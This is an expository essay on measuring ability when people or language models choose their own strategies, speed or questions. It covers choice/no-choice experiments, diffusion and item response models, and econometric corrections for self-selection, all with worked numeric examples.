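Psychologists have used similar designs to study outside aids other than calculators. These experiments are the closest human parallel to a model deciding whether to call a tool. In *Applying the choice/no‐choice methodology*, Lemaire and Lecacheur asked third and fifth graders to write down words, first choosing whether to consult a dictionary and then using each approach as instructed. The best predictor of how often the children used an approach was how effective it was. They spelled more accurately with a choice than without one, and the benefit was larger for the older children. Having a choice does not always help, since the Dutch pupils did no better choosing for themselves than when they had to write everything down.

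Other experiments ask people to judge whether two objects are the same when one is turned at an angle. Participants can rotate the object in their minds or turn a knob that rotates it on the screen. In one experiment in *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading*, participants used the knob on 23.6% of trials. They used it more when the object was further from upright, and less when the researchers made the knob stiffer (21.9% of trials, against 26.0% with a looser knob). The stiff knob also took about a fifth of a second longer to turn, so the drop may reflect time as well as effort. Either way, a small change in the effort or time needed to turn the knob changed how often people used it, although their ability to rotate objects mentally had stayed the same. How often a model uses a tool could similarly depend on how many steps the scaffold requires to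 call it.

### Objections to the method

Psychologists have debated the method's weaknesses at length, notably in the 2009 review *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*. One worry is that people carry out a strategy differently when they are required to use it. The division experiment partly tests this, because many pupils who chose to write down a calculation were later required to write down a matched one. Their accuracy was 66% when they chose to write and 68% when they had to, and their average time fell from 59 seconds to 54. The requirement seems to have made little difference, although practice may have helped on the later problems and the comparison covers only written work.

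People can also change an assigned strategy as they go. In earlier work with the grids, some participants who had to count blocks one by one, or in small groups, began counting whole rows once the grid was nearly full. Luwel and Verschaffel therefore report no results for block counting on grids with more than 42 blocks, or for subtraction on grids with fewer than 8. This kept the strategies distinct but removed the grids where one strategy has the greatest advantage over the other.

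Another difficulty is that having several strategies available itself impairs performance, an effect that the assigned conditions remove. In *Does the number of available strategies change how children perform cognitive tasks?*, Lemaire, Luwel and Brun asked 72 fifth and seventh graders to estimate sums such as 43 + 68 by rounding one number up and the other down. A cue above each sum told them which number to round up. The children took 5.1 seconds per sum when the cue stayed the same for a whole block and 5.6 seconds when it could change from one sum to the next. They never had to choose a strategy, so the extra half-second did not come from choosing, and the researchers suggest that it came from keeping both strategies ready. But the mixed block always came first, so the children had had more practice by the time they reached the easier condition.

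A more serious problem with the method, also seen in this experiment, is that the best strategy when only one is assigned can stop being the best once others are available. Fifth graders were about half a second faster rounding the first number down when they used one strategy at a time, but slightly faster rounding it up when the cued strategy varied unpredictably within a session. Mixing the assigned strategies in this way is one remedy, because it makes the assigned trials more like free choice.

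The order of conditions also matters, because people tend to continue with what they have just been doing. Lemaire and Leclere found that both young and older adults repeated the same strategy on consecutive problems more often than chance would predict (*Strategy Repetition in Young and Older Adults*). Schillemans's 2011 dissertation, *The Perseveration Effect in Individual's Strategy Choices*, examines how the last strategy a person used influences the next choice. Luwel, Schillemans and colleagues (2009) used block-counting tasks to show that changing strategy can also slow people down (*Does switching between strategies within the same task involve a cost?*). Experimenters therefore usually put the free-choice condition first, so that practice with an assigned strategy can't influence the choices. They vary the order of the assigned conditions among participants, but practice and tiredness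 can still affect the comparison between free and assigned work.

The experimenter must also decide in advance which strategies to assign. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, point out that a list of two or three may omit the best strategy for a problem. A broad category can also contain several strategies. "Mental calculation" in the division experiment covered five approaches, from formal procedures to guessing, so its 53% success rate averages over pupils' choices among them. Fagginger Auer could not easily assign narrower strategies, because Dutch schools differ in which ones they teach and some pupils would not have known how to use them. However, the mix of approaches within each category was similar whether pupils chose the category or were assigned it.

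Caviola and colleagues built their list of strategies by asking 155 children to explain, after each subtraction, how they had solved it. They then offered those strategies as options to a second group. This method makes the list less likely to omit an important strategy, but it depends on people describing their own thinking correctly. They may not notice steps that are fast and automatic, and young children may lack the words for what they did.

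### A version for language models

A faithful version for a language model needs one condition in which the model chooses its own strategy and one condition for each strategy, in which the model is told to use it. Every condition must use the same tasks, and the experimenter must check that the model used the strategy it was assigned. A few experiments on AI systems already follow parts of this design.

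The evaluator can first draw up the list of strategies from the free runs, as Caviola and colleagues did with children. Each strategy needs a definition that someone can check in the record of a run, such as "changes at most ten lines" or "runs the project's tests before submitting", rather than "is careful". In the assigned conditions, the model then attempts every task with every strategy, including combinations it would never choose. The scaffold, tools and token budget should stay the same unless one of them defines the strategy.

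In some respects this is easier with models than with people. If every run starts with an empty context and no stored memory, earlier problems can't give the model practice or tire it. The evaluator can also repeat each task many times to estimate a success rate for each strategy on that task, whereas Fagginger Auer had only one attempt per pupil. With 100 tasks, ten runs per task in each condition, and four conditions (one for each of three strategies and one in which the model chooses), the experiment takes 4,000 runs.

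Making a model follow the assigned strategy is harder. Participants in the grid experiment had to point to each square as they counted, so the experimenter could see which strategy they used. The equivalent for a model is a record of its actions, such as commands, tool calls and edits. The model's description of what it did is weaker evidence, for the same reasons children's reports are. Where possible, it is better to enforce a strategy than to request it, for instance by removing a tool or rejecting any patch longer than ten lines.

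Some runs will still depart from the assigned strategy. Discarding them would bring back selection bias, because a model may abandon a strategy mainly on the tasks where that strategy isn't working. The evaluator should report the success rate over all runs in a condition and the share of runs that complied. The success rate for compliant runs alone is also useful, but it may be too high.

The wording of an assignment can also reveal part of the answer, as Zhu and colleagues' instruction to preserve the original code did. One solution is to describe all the strategies in every prompt, including the free-choice prompt, so that the conditions differ only in what the model must do. These descriptions might affect what the model chooses, so the evaluator should also run the tasks with the ordinary prompt.

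The evaluator can measure adaptivity by finding the most successful assigned strategy for each task, averaging those success rates, and subtracting the free-choice score. The difference is how many points the model loses by its choices, but the evaluator will overestimate it by using the same runs to pick the best strategy and to measure its success rate. If three strategies each succeed half the time and the evaluator runs each one ten times, the highest of the three observed rates will average about 63% by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the runs to pick the best strategy for each task and the other half to measure how often it succeeds.

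## Measuring ability when people choose their own speed or questions

The choice/no-choice method suits cases where an experimenter can list a few strategies and assign each one. Working speed is harder to treat this way because it varies continuously. People taking a test usually make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and have built statistical models that use response times to adjust for it. Examiners face a related problem when they let candidates choose which questions to answer.

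### Caution and the quality of evidence

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model describes quick decisions between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time, which pushes a running total toward one option or the other, and answers when the total reaches either of two boundaries. The drift rate is how fast evidence builds up on average, and *Proactive interference in aging* describes it as a measure of processing efficiency. The distance between the boundaries measures caution. When they are farther apart, a person takes longer to answer, but noise is less likely to push the total to the wrong one. The model also includes a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

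Let v be the drift rate, a the distance between the boundaries and s the amount of noise. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, the probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

P = 1/(1 + exp(−va/s²))

T = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. The table below gives an invented example with s = 1 and times in seconds.

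| | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 0.21 |
| Ben, if as cautious as Anna | 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 0.60 |

Ben has better evidence but scores 6 points lower because he answers quickly. If he were as cautious as Anna, he would be more accurate than her and still finish sooner.

A researcher could not tell this from the percentages alone, because accuracy depends on the product va, which is 2 for Anna and 1.5 for Ben. The decision time gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives v = √(L(2P − 1)/2T), where L is ln(P/(1 − P)). For Ben, that is the square root of 1.5 × 0.635/0.423, or 1.5. Recorded times also include the non-decision time, so researchers need a further measurement, such as how much the times vary from trial to trial.

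The model can therefore estimate how well Ben would do if he took more care, without anyone making him do so. This estimate assumes that his drift rate would stay the same if his caution changed.

Older adults tend to respond more slowly than young adults, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they process information less well. *Age-related fornix decline predicts conservative response strategy-based slowing in perceptual decision-making* found that older participants were slower than younger ones but did not differ in accuracy or drift rate. The older participants had wider boundaries and longer non-decision times, and the analysis identified the wider boundaries as the main reason they were slower. Judged by response times alone, their caution on this task would have looked like a loss of ability.

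On other tasks, drift rates do differ between older and younger adults. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* found that older adults had wider boundaries across tasks, by an average of 0.73 standard deviations. Their drift rates were lower on perceptual and memory tasks but higher when deciding whether a string of letters was a word. According to the review *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*, in one study practice narrowed older people's boundaries until they were close to younger people's. This suggests that at least part of the difference in caution is a strategy rather than a fixed limit.

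### Scores on a common scale

Most tests are longer and more varied than a series of left-or-right decisions. To score them, test designers often use item response theory, which places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. An ability one unit higher gives 73%, and two units higher gives 88%. Once the difficulties are known, people who answered different questions can be compared.

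This formula has the same form as the accuracy formula in the diffusion model. If s = 1, the two agree when θ − b = va. On questions of difficulty zero, Anna would have an ability of 2 and Ben an ability of 1.5, so the Rasch model would rank Anna higher. Item response theory corrects for the difficulty of the questions, but its measure of ability still depends on both the quality of someone's evidence and their caution.

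### Modelling answers and times together

Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, combined item response theory with a model of response times. For each person and question, the time T follows

ln T = β − τ + random error

where β is how much time the question demands and τ is the person's speed. If a question typically takes 60 seconds for a person with τ = 0, it typically takes about 36 seconds for someone with τ = 0.5. A higher level of the framework estimates how ability and speed are correlated across people. If they are correlated, response times help to estimate ability, and answers help to estimate speed.

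The model needs β because a long response time doesn't necessarily mean the person worked slowly. In an example from van der Linden's *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), one person adds two numbers in 9 seconds and another adds four in 13. The second person took longer but may have worked faster.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy happens within each person, so the correlation between ability and speed across people does not measure it. Able people may be both faster and more accurate than others, even though each of them would make more mistakes if they sped up. Van der Linden concludes that the only way to demonstrate the trade-off is to make someone work faster or slower and check the effect on their success rate.

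Correlations can also come from how a test selects its questions. In a computerized adaptive test, a program gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Van der Linden describes one such test in which ability and speed were unrelated, yet more able people spent substantially more time. Harder questions tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.65), and more able people received more of them. Similarly, an evaluator who compares the reasoning lengths of two models that worked on different tasks could mistake a difference between the tasks for a difference between the models.

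Even a well-fitted joint model describes people only at the speeds they chose. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, explain that it measures "effective" ability and speed, at an unknown point on each person's trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the same person put more emphasis on accuracy, they would show higher ability and lower speed. Van der Linden accepts that test scores reflect the order of people's abilities only if everyone works at the same speed, and that otherwise the scores are "confounded with their decisions on speed". The joint model makes fewer assumptions than the diffusion model about how people reach an answer, but it cannot predict how Ben would score if he slowed down.

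It also assumes that each person works at one speed throughout the test, so it doesn't allow for changes of strategy. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* relaxes this assumption by letting each answer come from either a faster or a slower state. This version may suit language models better, since some answer one question immediately and reason at length about the next.

### When candidates choose their questions

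An exam may offer five essay topics and ask students to answer any three. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, reports that the practice goes back at least to an Oxford examination of 1858. Supporters say it is fairer to students whose teachers covered different topics. But if the topics differ in difficulty, examiners can't compare scores without adjusting for it, and that requires knowing how students would have done on the topics they skipped.

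When candidates choose which question to answer, the harder question can have the higher success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates choose question X and 60% of them succeed, while the other 40 choose question Y and 70% succeed. Suppose also that those who chose Y had happened to revise that topic, and that only 30% of the others could have answered it. If everyone had attempted both questions, the success rate on Y would have been 46%. If the candidates who skipped X would have done as well on it as those who chose it, the rate on X would have stayed at 60%, making Y the harder question.

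Item response theory can correct for this if the people who chose Y were better at the subject overall, because they would also have done better on the compulsory questions, but not if the two groups did equally well on those questions and differed only in what they had revised. More generally, Bradlow and Thomas (1998) state in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* that, except in extraordinary circumstances, standard methods are valid only if people's choices provide no information beyond their observed answers about their ability or how they would have answered the questions they skipped. We cannot check this condition from exam records, because the skipped questions have no answers.

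Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, obtained the missing answers by asking students which questions they would choose, then requiring them to answer all of them. Their experiment involved 213 high school students who took the college-level Advanced Placement chemistry exam. In one pair of multiple-choice questions, number 12 was much harder than number 11. Patterson reports that the students who preferred number 12 did better on number 11. An examiner who saw only their answers to number 12 would have underestimated their ability, much as the invented model B looks weaker than it is when it picks the hard strategy.

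Thissen and colleagues concluded that choice on a fair test "is only possible when it is unnecessary". If an examiner can adjust for the difficulty of each question, candidates gain nothing by choosing. If some candidates would do much better on one topic for reasons that the rest of the test does not reveal, choice helps them, but the examiner cannot make the adjustment. In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) allow that a test can include choice if its designers first collect answers from motivated people who did not choose their questions, which amounts to adding an assigned condition.

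Other experiments suggest that people often choose well, though far from always. Patterson describes a study by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang in which people chose between two essay topics and then wrote on both. Between 61% and 92% got their higher mark on the topic they had chosen, depending on which topic it was.

*An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items* (Liu and Wang, 2015) used the same design to test a statistical remedy. 513 students aged about 14 saw seven pairs of mathematics questions, said which question in each pair they preferred, and then answered both. Liu and Wang hid the answers to the unchosen questions and tried to recover the full results. Models that included a separate trait for choice came closer than standard item response models. This trait was positively correlated with mathematical ability, so the missing answers could not safely be ignored.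 Liu and Wang still needed the full set of answers to check that the remedy worked.

The link between ability and choosing harder questions seems to vary. Patterson cites research by Fitzpatrick and Yen in which third and fifth graders who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores. The pattern was less clear among eighth graders because some abler pupils also chose an easy question. When choice and ability are closely related, people's choices provide information about their ability. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, argue that a record of which questions people chose, without any of their answers, may measure proficiency as reliably as marking the test.

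### When candidates choose the difficulty

In a self-adapted test, the test-taker picks a difficulty level for each question, and a program supplies a question at that level. Comparing raw percentages is unfair here, but item response theory can correct for difficulty. Suppose Carla always picks questions of difficulty −1 and gets 85% right, while Dev always picks difficulty 1 and gets 55% right. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives θ = b + ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0.73 for Carla and 1.20 for Dev. Dev is more able, even though he scored 30 percentage points lower. We would expect him to get 90% of Carla's questions right.

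The correction works because the test designer can measure the difficulty of each question beforehand, using people who did not choose it. The program also picks the question within each level, so Carla cannot select topics she knows. Her choices affect how precisely the test measures her ability, since a question is most informative when the chance of success, P, is 50%. The information from one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), so Carla needs about twice as many questions as someone who succeeds half the time to be measured with the same precision.

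A strategy may not be equally hard for every model, so an evaluator may not be able to adjust scores for strategy choice in the same way, by giving each strategy a single difficulty. Based on the success rates of the invented models A and B, for instance, the hard strategy is 2.2 units more difficult than the easy one for A on the Rasch scale, but only 1.7 units for B. No single adjustment would be right for both, so the evaluator would need assigned runs from each model.

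### How far the methods carry over to language models

Item response theory carries over easily to AI models because it needs only a record of which models solved which tasks. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each benchmark question is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They then built an adaptive test that gives each model the most informative questions. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, this test measured models more accurately than a random selection of questions fifty times as large.

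Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

A model's contribution to success can be separated from its scaffold's because many models appear with more than one scaffold, and many scaffolds with more than one model. The resulting estimates predict success for pairings that nobody has yet tested. The model's estimated contribution still includes the effect of its strategy choices.

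Evaluations of language models need a substitute for response time. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a word-recognition test designed for people, but rejected its response times because they depend on such things as hardware and software optimization. Reasoning length avoids this problem and behaves like human response time in some respects. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on the everyday reasoning problems that people were more likely to get wrong. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, the length of models' output grew in proportion to the size of the logic puzzles, and the paper suggests using the same puzzles to test whether human response times follow this pattern.

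Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, fitted a version of van der Linden's joint model to data from more than 80 open models, using reasoning length instead of response time. On all four sets of competition mathematics problems they tested, more able models wrote longer reasoning, and the relationship was stronger on the harder sets. Including length also reduced the average error in predicting whether a model would answer a new question correctly, from 0.27 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

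It also changed some rankings. The table compares three Qwen models on the 30 questions of AIME25, the hardest set.

| | Correct answers | Average reasoning length | Order by answers alone | Order with length included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

The Instruct model overtook the Thinking model despite giving one fewer correct answer, largely because it reasoned for longer. Giving credit for length is reasonable if the aim is to predict results on similar questions, since length and ability go together in this group of models. But the score still depends on strategy choice, so a developer might raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

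Van der Linden's warning about correlations across people also applies to models. Training may have made some models both stronger and more verbose, in which case making a given model write more might not help it. Xu and colleagues add that some models may reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which would violate their assumption that length and ability are related in the same way for every model.

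The diffusion model is harder to apply because tokens are not samples of evidence. In the diffusion model, each new sample is independent and points, on average, in the same direction. A language model's next token depends on the ones it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. Many tasks also have far more than two possible answers, and reasoning can stop because the model reaches its token budget rather than because it has settled on an answer.

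These differences matter most when extra reasoning lowers accuracy. In the diffusion model, more caution raises accuracy if the drift is positive and lowers it only if the drift is negative, meaning that the evidence tends to favour the wrong answer. With v = −0.5 and s = 1, widening the boundaries from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 38% to 27%. Some questions may mislead a language model in this way, but the same drop could occur because a model started well and made mistakes later, which a constant drift cannot describe.

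An evaluator can check part of the analogy by running the same prompt many times. The simple diffusion model predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long on average, so a clear difference in reasoning length between them would be evidence against that model. More elaborate versions, in which the drift varies between trials, can account for wrong answers that take longer than right ones.

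Changing the model's caution directly would be more informative. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses effort settings as a counterpart to the time pressure and forced delays that psychologists impose on people. But an evaluator would have to assume that the setting changes only the boundary to interpret such an experiment with the diffusion model. This assumption is doubtful for agents, because a higher setting can also change how they approach a task.

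## Econometric corrections for self-selected outcomes

Thissen and colleagues learned how students would do on questions they had skipped by making them answer those questions too. Economists can rarely run this kind of experiment, since they cannot make fishermen hunt to see what they would earn. Instead, they have developed methods to estimate the missing outcomes from records of what people chose. The same methods can work for a language model that picks its own strategy, but most of them need the records to include something that affected which strategy the model chose without affecting how well the model carried it out.

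### Hunters and fishermen

In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) contrasts statisticians, who first studied plots of land that were assigned different fertilisers, with economists, who first studied people who chose their own treatments with the outcome in mind. One of his examples comes from A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described people choosing between hunting and fishing according to which would earn them more.

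Suppose half the people in a village would earn 60 a day hunting or 90 fishing, and the other half would earn 50 hunting or 40 fishing. The first half fish and the second half hunt, so fishermen earn 40 more than hunters. But the village's average would be only 10 higher if everyone fished (65) than if everyone hunted (55), and a hunter who switched to fishing would lose 10 a day. The best hunters are fishing, so the current hunters' pay of 50 understates the 55 that the village would average if everyone hunted.

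For a language model, strategies correspond to occupations and tasks to villagers, so success rates from free runs, in which the model chooses its own strategy, can mislead in the same way.

Roy's villagers care only about earnings. Heckman (2021), in *Generalized Roy Model*, adds a cost, so that a person picks option 1 over option 0 when

Y₁ − Y₀ − C > 0

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two options and C is the extra cost of option 1. For a model, C could stand for extra tokens, or for anything else that training has taught it to avoid. The cost also gives the analyst something to work with, because a change in C can shift choices while leaving both outcomes alone.

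Without such a change, any distribution of recorded earnings is compatible with hunting and fishing skills being unrelated, as Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017) point out in *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model*. To draw stronger conclusions, economists have often made assumptions about how skills are distributed. Roy assumed that the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve, which implies that free choice makes earnings more equal than random assignment would. According to Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, most of his model's main implications also hold if differences in skill follow a log-concave distribution, which belongs to a broader family of single-peaked shapes.

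### Heckman's two steps

James Heckman studied women's work, where wages are missing for women without paid jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting bias as caused by leaving a variable out of a regression. If the analyst can calculate that variable and include it, ordinary regression works again.

Suppose a benchmark marks each solution from 0 to 100, and an evaluator wants to know what a model would average if it planned coarsely on every task. The records show marks for coarse planning only where the model chose it. Heckman's method uses two equations:

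Choice: the model plans coarsely if wγ + u > 0

Outcome: mark with a coarse plan = xβ + ε

Here w and x are recorded features of the run, γ and β are their weights, and u and ε cover everything unrecorded. The unrecorded parts may be correlated. A task with an obvious structure, for example, may both invite a coarse plan and go well with one. If u and ε follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and u has a standard deviation of 1, the average mark in the coarse runs is

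xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ)

σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at wγ, and Φ is the area to its left, which equals the share of such runs in which the model plans coarsely. Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is 1.16 when the model plans coarsely in 30% of runs and 0.50 when it does so in 70%, and it approaches zero as the share approaches 100%, because there is then almost no selection left to correct.

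The first step is to fit the choice equation to all runs, including those with fine plans, and calculate λ for each. The second is to regress the marks from the coarse runs on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β without the selection bias.

Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns half the runs an ordinary prompt and the other half a prompt that encourages larger steps. With the ordinary prompt, the model plans coarsely in 30% of runs, and those runs average 71.6 marks. With the second prompt, it plans coarsely in 70% of runs, and those average 65.0. If the prompt affects only the choice between coarse and fine planning, ρσ is (71.6 − 65.0)/(1.16 − 0.50), or 10. The average mark for coarse planning on all tasks is then 71.6 − 10 × 1.16 = 60, almost 12 marks below the average observed for coarse runs with the ordinary prompt. The same calculation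 for the fine runs gives the average for comparison.

With the ordinary prompt alone, the evaluator would have one equation, 71.6 = β + 1.16ρσ, and two unknowns, β and ρσ. Task length might also shift the model's choices, but it probably affects the marks as well. The method could then separate the two effects only because λ is curved while the outcome equation is assumed to be linear. The curve is slight, since λ is 0.80 when the model plans coarsely half the time, compared with 0.83 on a straight line between the two values above. In this example that difference amounts to 0.3 of a mark, so a small error in the assumed effect of task length could produce a large error in the correction.

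The method therefore needs an instrument, a variable that influences which strategy the model chooses and affects success only through that choice. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization*, note that the data can confirm the first condition but not the second. They suggest that in surveys, the interviewer's gender or the contact method might serve as an instrument, since either could affect who responds without being related to what the researchers want to measure.

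### When the outcome is pass or fail

Most benchmarks record only whether a run passed, and a normally distributed error cannot be added to a result that is either 0 or 1. One remedy is to assume that each result depends on an unobserved score, xβ + ε, so that a run passes if the score is above 0, and to estimate choice and success together. Gill and Qiao used this approach with their students.

Suppose a model chooses a strategy on half of all tasks and would pass half of all tasks if it always used that strategy. Its pass rate on the tasks where it chose the strategy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67% if ρ = 0.5. But another model could have the same pass rate, and also choose the strategy half the time, if its choices were unrelated to the outcome and it would pass 67% of all tasks by always using the strategy. Because a pass rate is a single number, it lacks even the weak clues that the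 spread of marks can provide.

Gkatzionis and colleagues also test a method by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth that can handle pass-or-fail outcomes. It relies on the fact that, for any outcome,

observed average = overall average + gap × share of runs that did not use the strategy

where the gap is the difference between how the strategy does in runs that used it and how it would have done in the others. The method assumes that the instrument does not change the gap. For the marks above, the gap is (71.6 − 65.0)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 16.5 and the overall average is again 60, this time without a bell curve. For pass-or-fail results, the method can apply the same assumption to odds instead of averages. In simulations, both this method and Heckman's reduced selection bias, but in some settings their estimates were very imprecise.

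### What a randomised prompt can show

With an instrument, an evaluator can also estimate the effect of a strategy using the Wald ratio, which divides the change in success rate by the change in how often the strategy is used. Suppose the second prompt raises coarse planning from 30% to 70% of runs and lowers overall success from 62% to 54%. If the prompt affects success only through the plan, the 8-point drop comes entirely from the 40% of runs that it switched to coarse planning. The effect of coarse planning in those runs is therefore −8/0.4, or −20 percentage points.

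The invented figures below show where the drop comes from. Each run uses only one prompt, so the groups also depend on what the model would have done with the other prompt.

| Plan | Share of runs | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse with either prompt | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Coarse only with the second prompt | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Fine with either prompt | 30% | 50% | 50% |
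| All runs | 100% | 62% | 54% |

Results from the ordinary prompt alone would suggest the opposite conclusion. Coarse runs succeed 70% of the time and fine runs, which combine the second and third groups, succeed 59%. Coarse planning looks 11 points better because the model chooses it where the model is likely to succeed anyway.

The estimate of −20 applies only to the second group, so we cannot use it to infer whether the first group would do better with fine plans or the third with coarse ones. In studies of people, researchers usually cannot identify the individuals whose choices an instrument changed. With a model, an evaluator can repeat each task many times with both prompts and see on which tasks the share of coarse plans changes. A task on which that share rises from 10% to 90% counts four times as much toward the estimate as one on which it rises from 40% to 60%.

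The calculation also assumes that the prompt never makes a plan finer. Suppose it moves 50% of runs to coarse plans, which lowers success in those runs by 10 points, and 10% of runs to fine plans, which lowers success in those runs by 30 points. The share of runs with coarse plans still rises by 40 points and overall success still falls by 8, so the estimate is still −20 points. But the true effect of coarse planning is −10 points in the first set of runs and +30 in the second.

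A more likely problem is that the prompt also changes how well the model carries out its plan. Asking for larger steps may make it check its work less. If the prompt directly lowers every run's score by 4 points, whatever the plan, then only the other 4 points of the drop come from planning, and the true effect is −4/0.4, or −10. If the prompt instead improves execution by 4 points, the true effect is −30. Each point of direct effect shifts the estimate by 2.5 points, and the error would be larger with an instrument that changed the plan in fewer runs.

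An evaluator can check whether the prompt alters execution as well as the plan by looking at tasks where the model plans in the same way with both prompts. If the prompt affects only the plan, the success rate on these tasks should not change. Another check is to give the model a finished plan and vary only the prompt. Passing both checks would make the estimate more credible but would not prove it right, since the prompt might alter execution only on the tasks where it also alters the plan.

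### Stronger prompts and bounds

A single instrument gives one average effect, which can hide large differences between runs. In *Roy Models of Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2023), a person chooses an option if the push toward it exceeds their resistance. The marginal treatment effect is the effect for people with a given level of resistance, who would change their choice if the push were slightly stronger.

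Suppose a third, milder prompt produces coarse plans in 50% of runs and a success rate of 60%. Going from the ordinary prompt to the mild one switches 20% of runs to coarse plans and lowers the success rate by 2 points, which implies an effect of −10 points in the runs that switched. Going from the mild prompt to the strong one switches another 20% and lowers the success rate by 6 points, an effect of −30. The original estimate of −20 is the average of these two effects. Switching did more harm in the runs that needed the strong prompt, as we would expect if the model can partly predict when a coarse plan will work.

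To find the average effect across all runs in this way, the evaluator would need prompts that moved coarse planning from 0% to 100% of runs. Without such prompts, the data can still bound the effect. In the table above, the first group's success rate with fine plans and the third group's with coarse plans are unknown, and each could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall success rate would therefore be between 39% and 69% if every run used coarse plans, and between 41% and 71% if every run used fine plans. The average effect of planning coarsely rather than finely is thus between −32 and +28 percentage points. Assuming a constant gap in percentage points, in the manner of Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth, narrows this range to a single estimate of −20, but that estimate depends on applying the assumption to runs whose planning neither prompt changed.

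Evaluators can also bound a model's score under a single strategy without an instrument. The invented model B from the earlier sections makes small repairs on 40% of bugs and fixes 85% of those. It rewrites the code for the other 60% and fixes half of those. If it made small repairs everywhere, it would score at least 34%, from the bugs it already fixes that way, and at most 94%. Mourifié and colleagues derive narrower bounds for people who always choose an option that succeeds if there is one. If B chose that well, small repairs could fix no more of the other bugs than rewriting did, and the upper limit would fall to 64%. This is B's current score, so B could not gain by switching to small repairs everywhere, but that conclusion follows from the assumption that B already chooses well.

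Mourifié and colleagues show that the data can contradict this assumption only if an observable factor affects success with just one of the options. Suppose B uses a certain tool only for rewrites. If that tool breaks and B's overall score on the same bugs falls to 30%, then B cannot be a perfect chooser, because a perfect chooser would still score at least 34% by making small repairs.

Bounds can be too wide to be useful, and narrowing them requires further assumptions. In an invented example in Honoré and Hu (2020), *Selection Without Exclusion*, the true effect is 1, and a standard method with few assumptions gives bounds of 0.39 and 1.24. Honoré and Hu narrow the range to 0.63 to 1.00 by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone and that the unrecorded influences are unrelated to the variable under study. The first assumption would be hard to defend for strategies, because the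 same plan can help on one task and hurt on another.

### Weightlifters who announce the difficulty

Competitive weightlifters choose how much weight to attempt and publicly announce it before each lift. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to study choice and performance separately. Its data cover 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

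Each athlete has three attempts at the snatch, in which the bar goes overhead in one movement, and then three at the clean and jerk, which takes two movements and allows heavier weights. The final score is the sum of the athlete's heaviest successful snatch and heaviest successful clean and jerk. An athlete must add at least 1 kg after a successful lift but may repeat the weight or raise it after a failed one.

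| Attempt | Average weight announced | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Snatch, first | 122.4 kg | 73% |
| Snatch, second | 126.0 kg | 57% |
| Snatch, third | 128.0 kg | 40% |
| Clean and jerk, first | 150.6 kg | 81% |
| Clean and jerk, second | 154.8 kg | 56% |
| Clean and jerk, third | 156.8 kg | 32% |

The athletes attempt heavier weights as they go, so the last column alone doesn't show that they tire quickly. Genakos and Pagliero describe an athlete's ability as a curve that gives the chance of success at each weight. A better athlete has a curve further to the right, and choosing a weight means choosing a point on the curve. In the terms used here for AI models, the curve is competence and announcing a weight is strategy choice.

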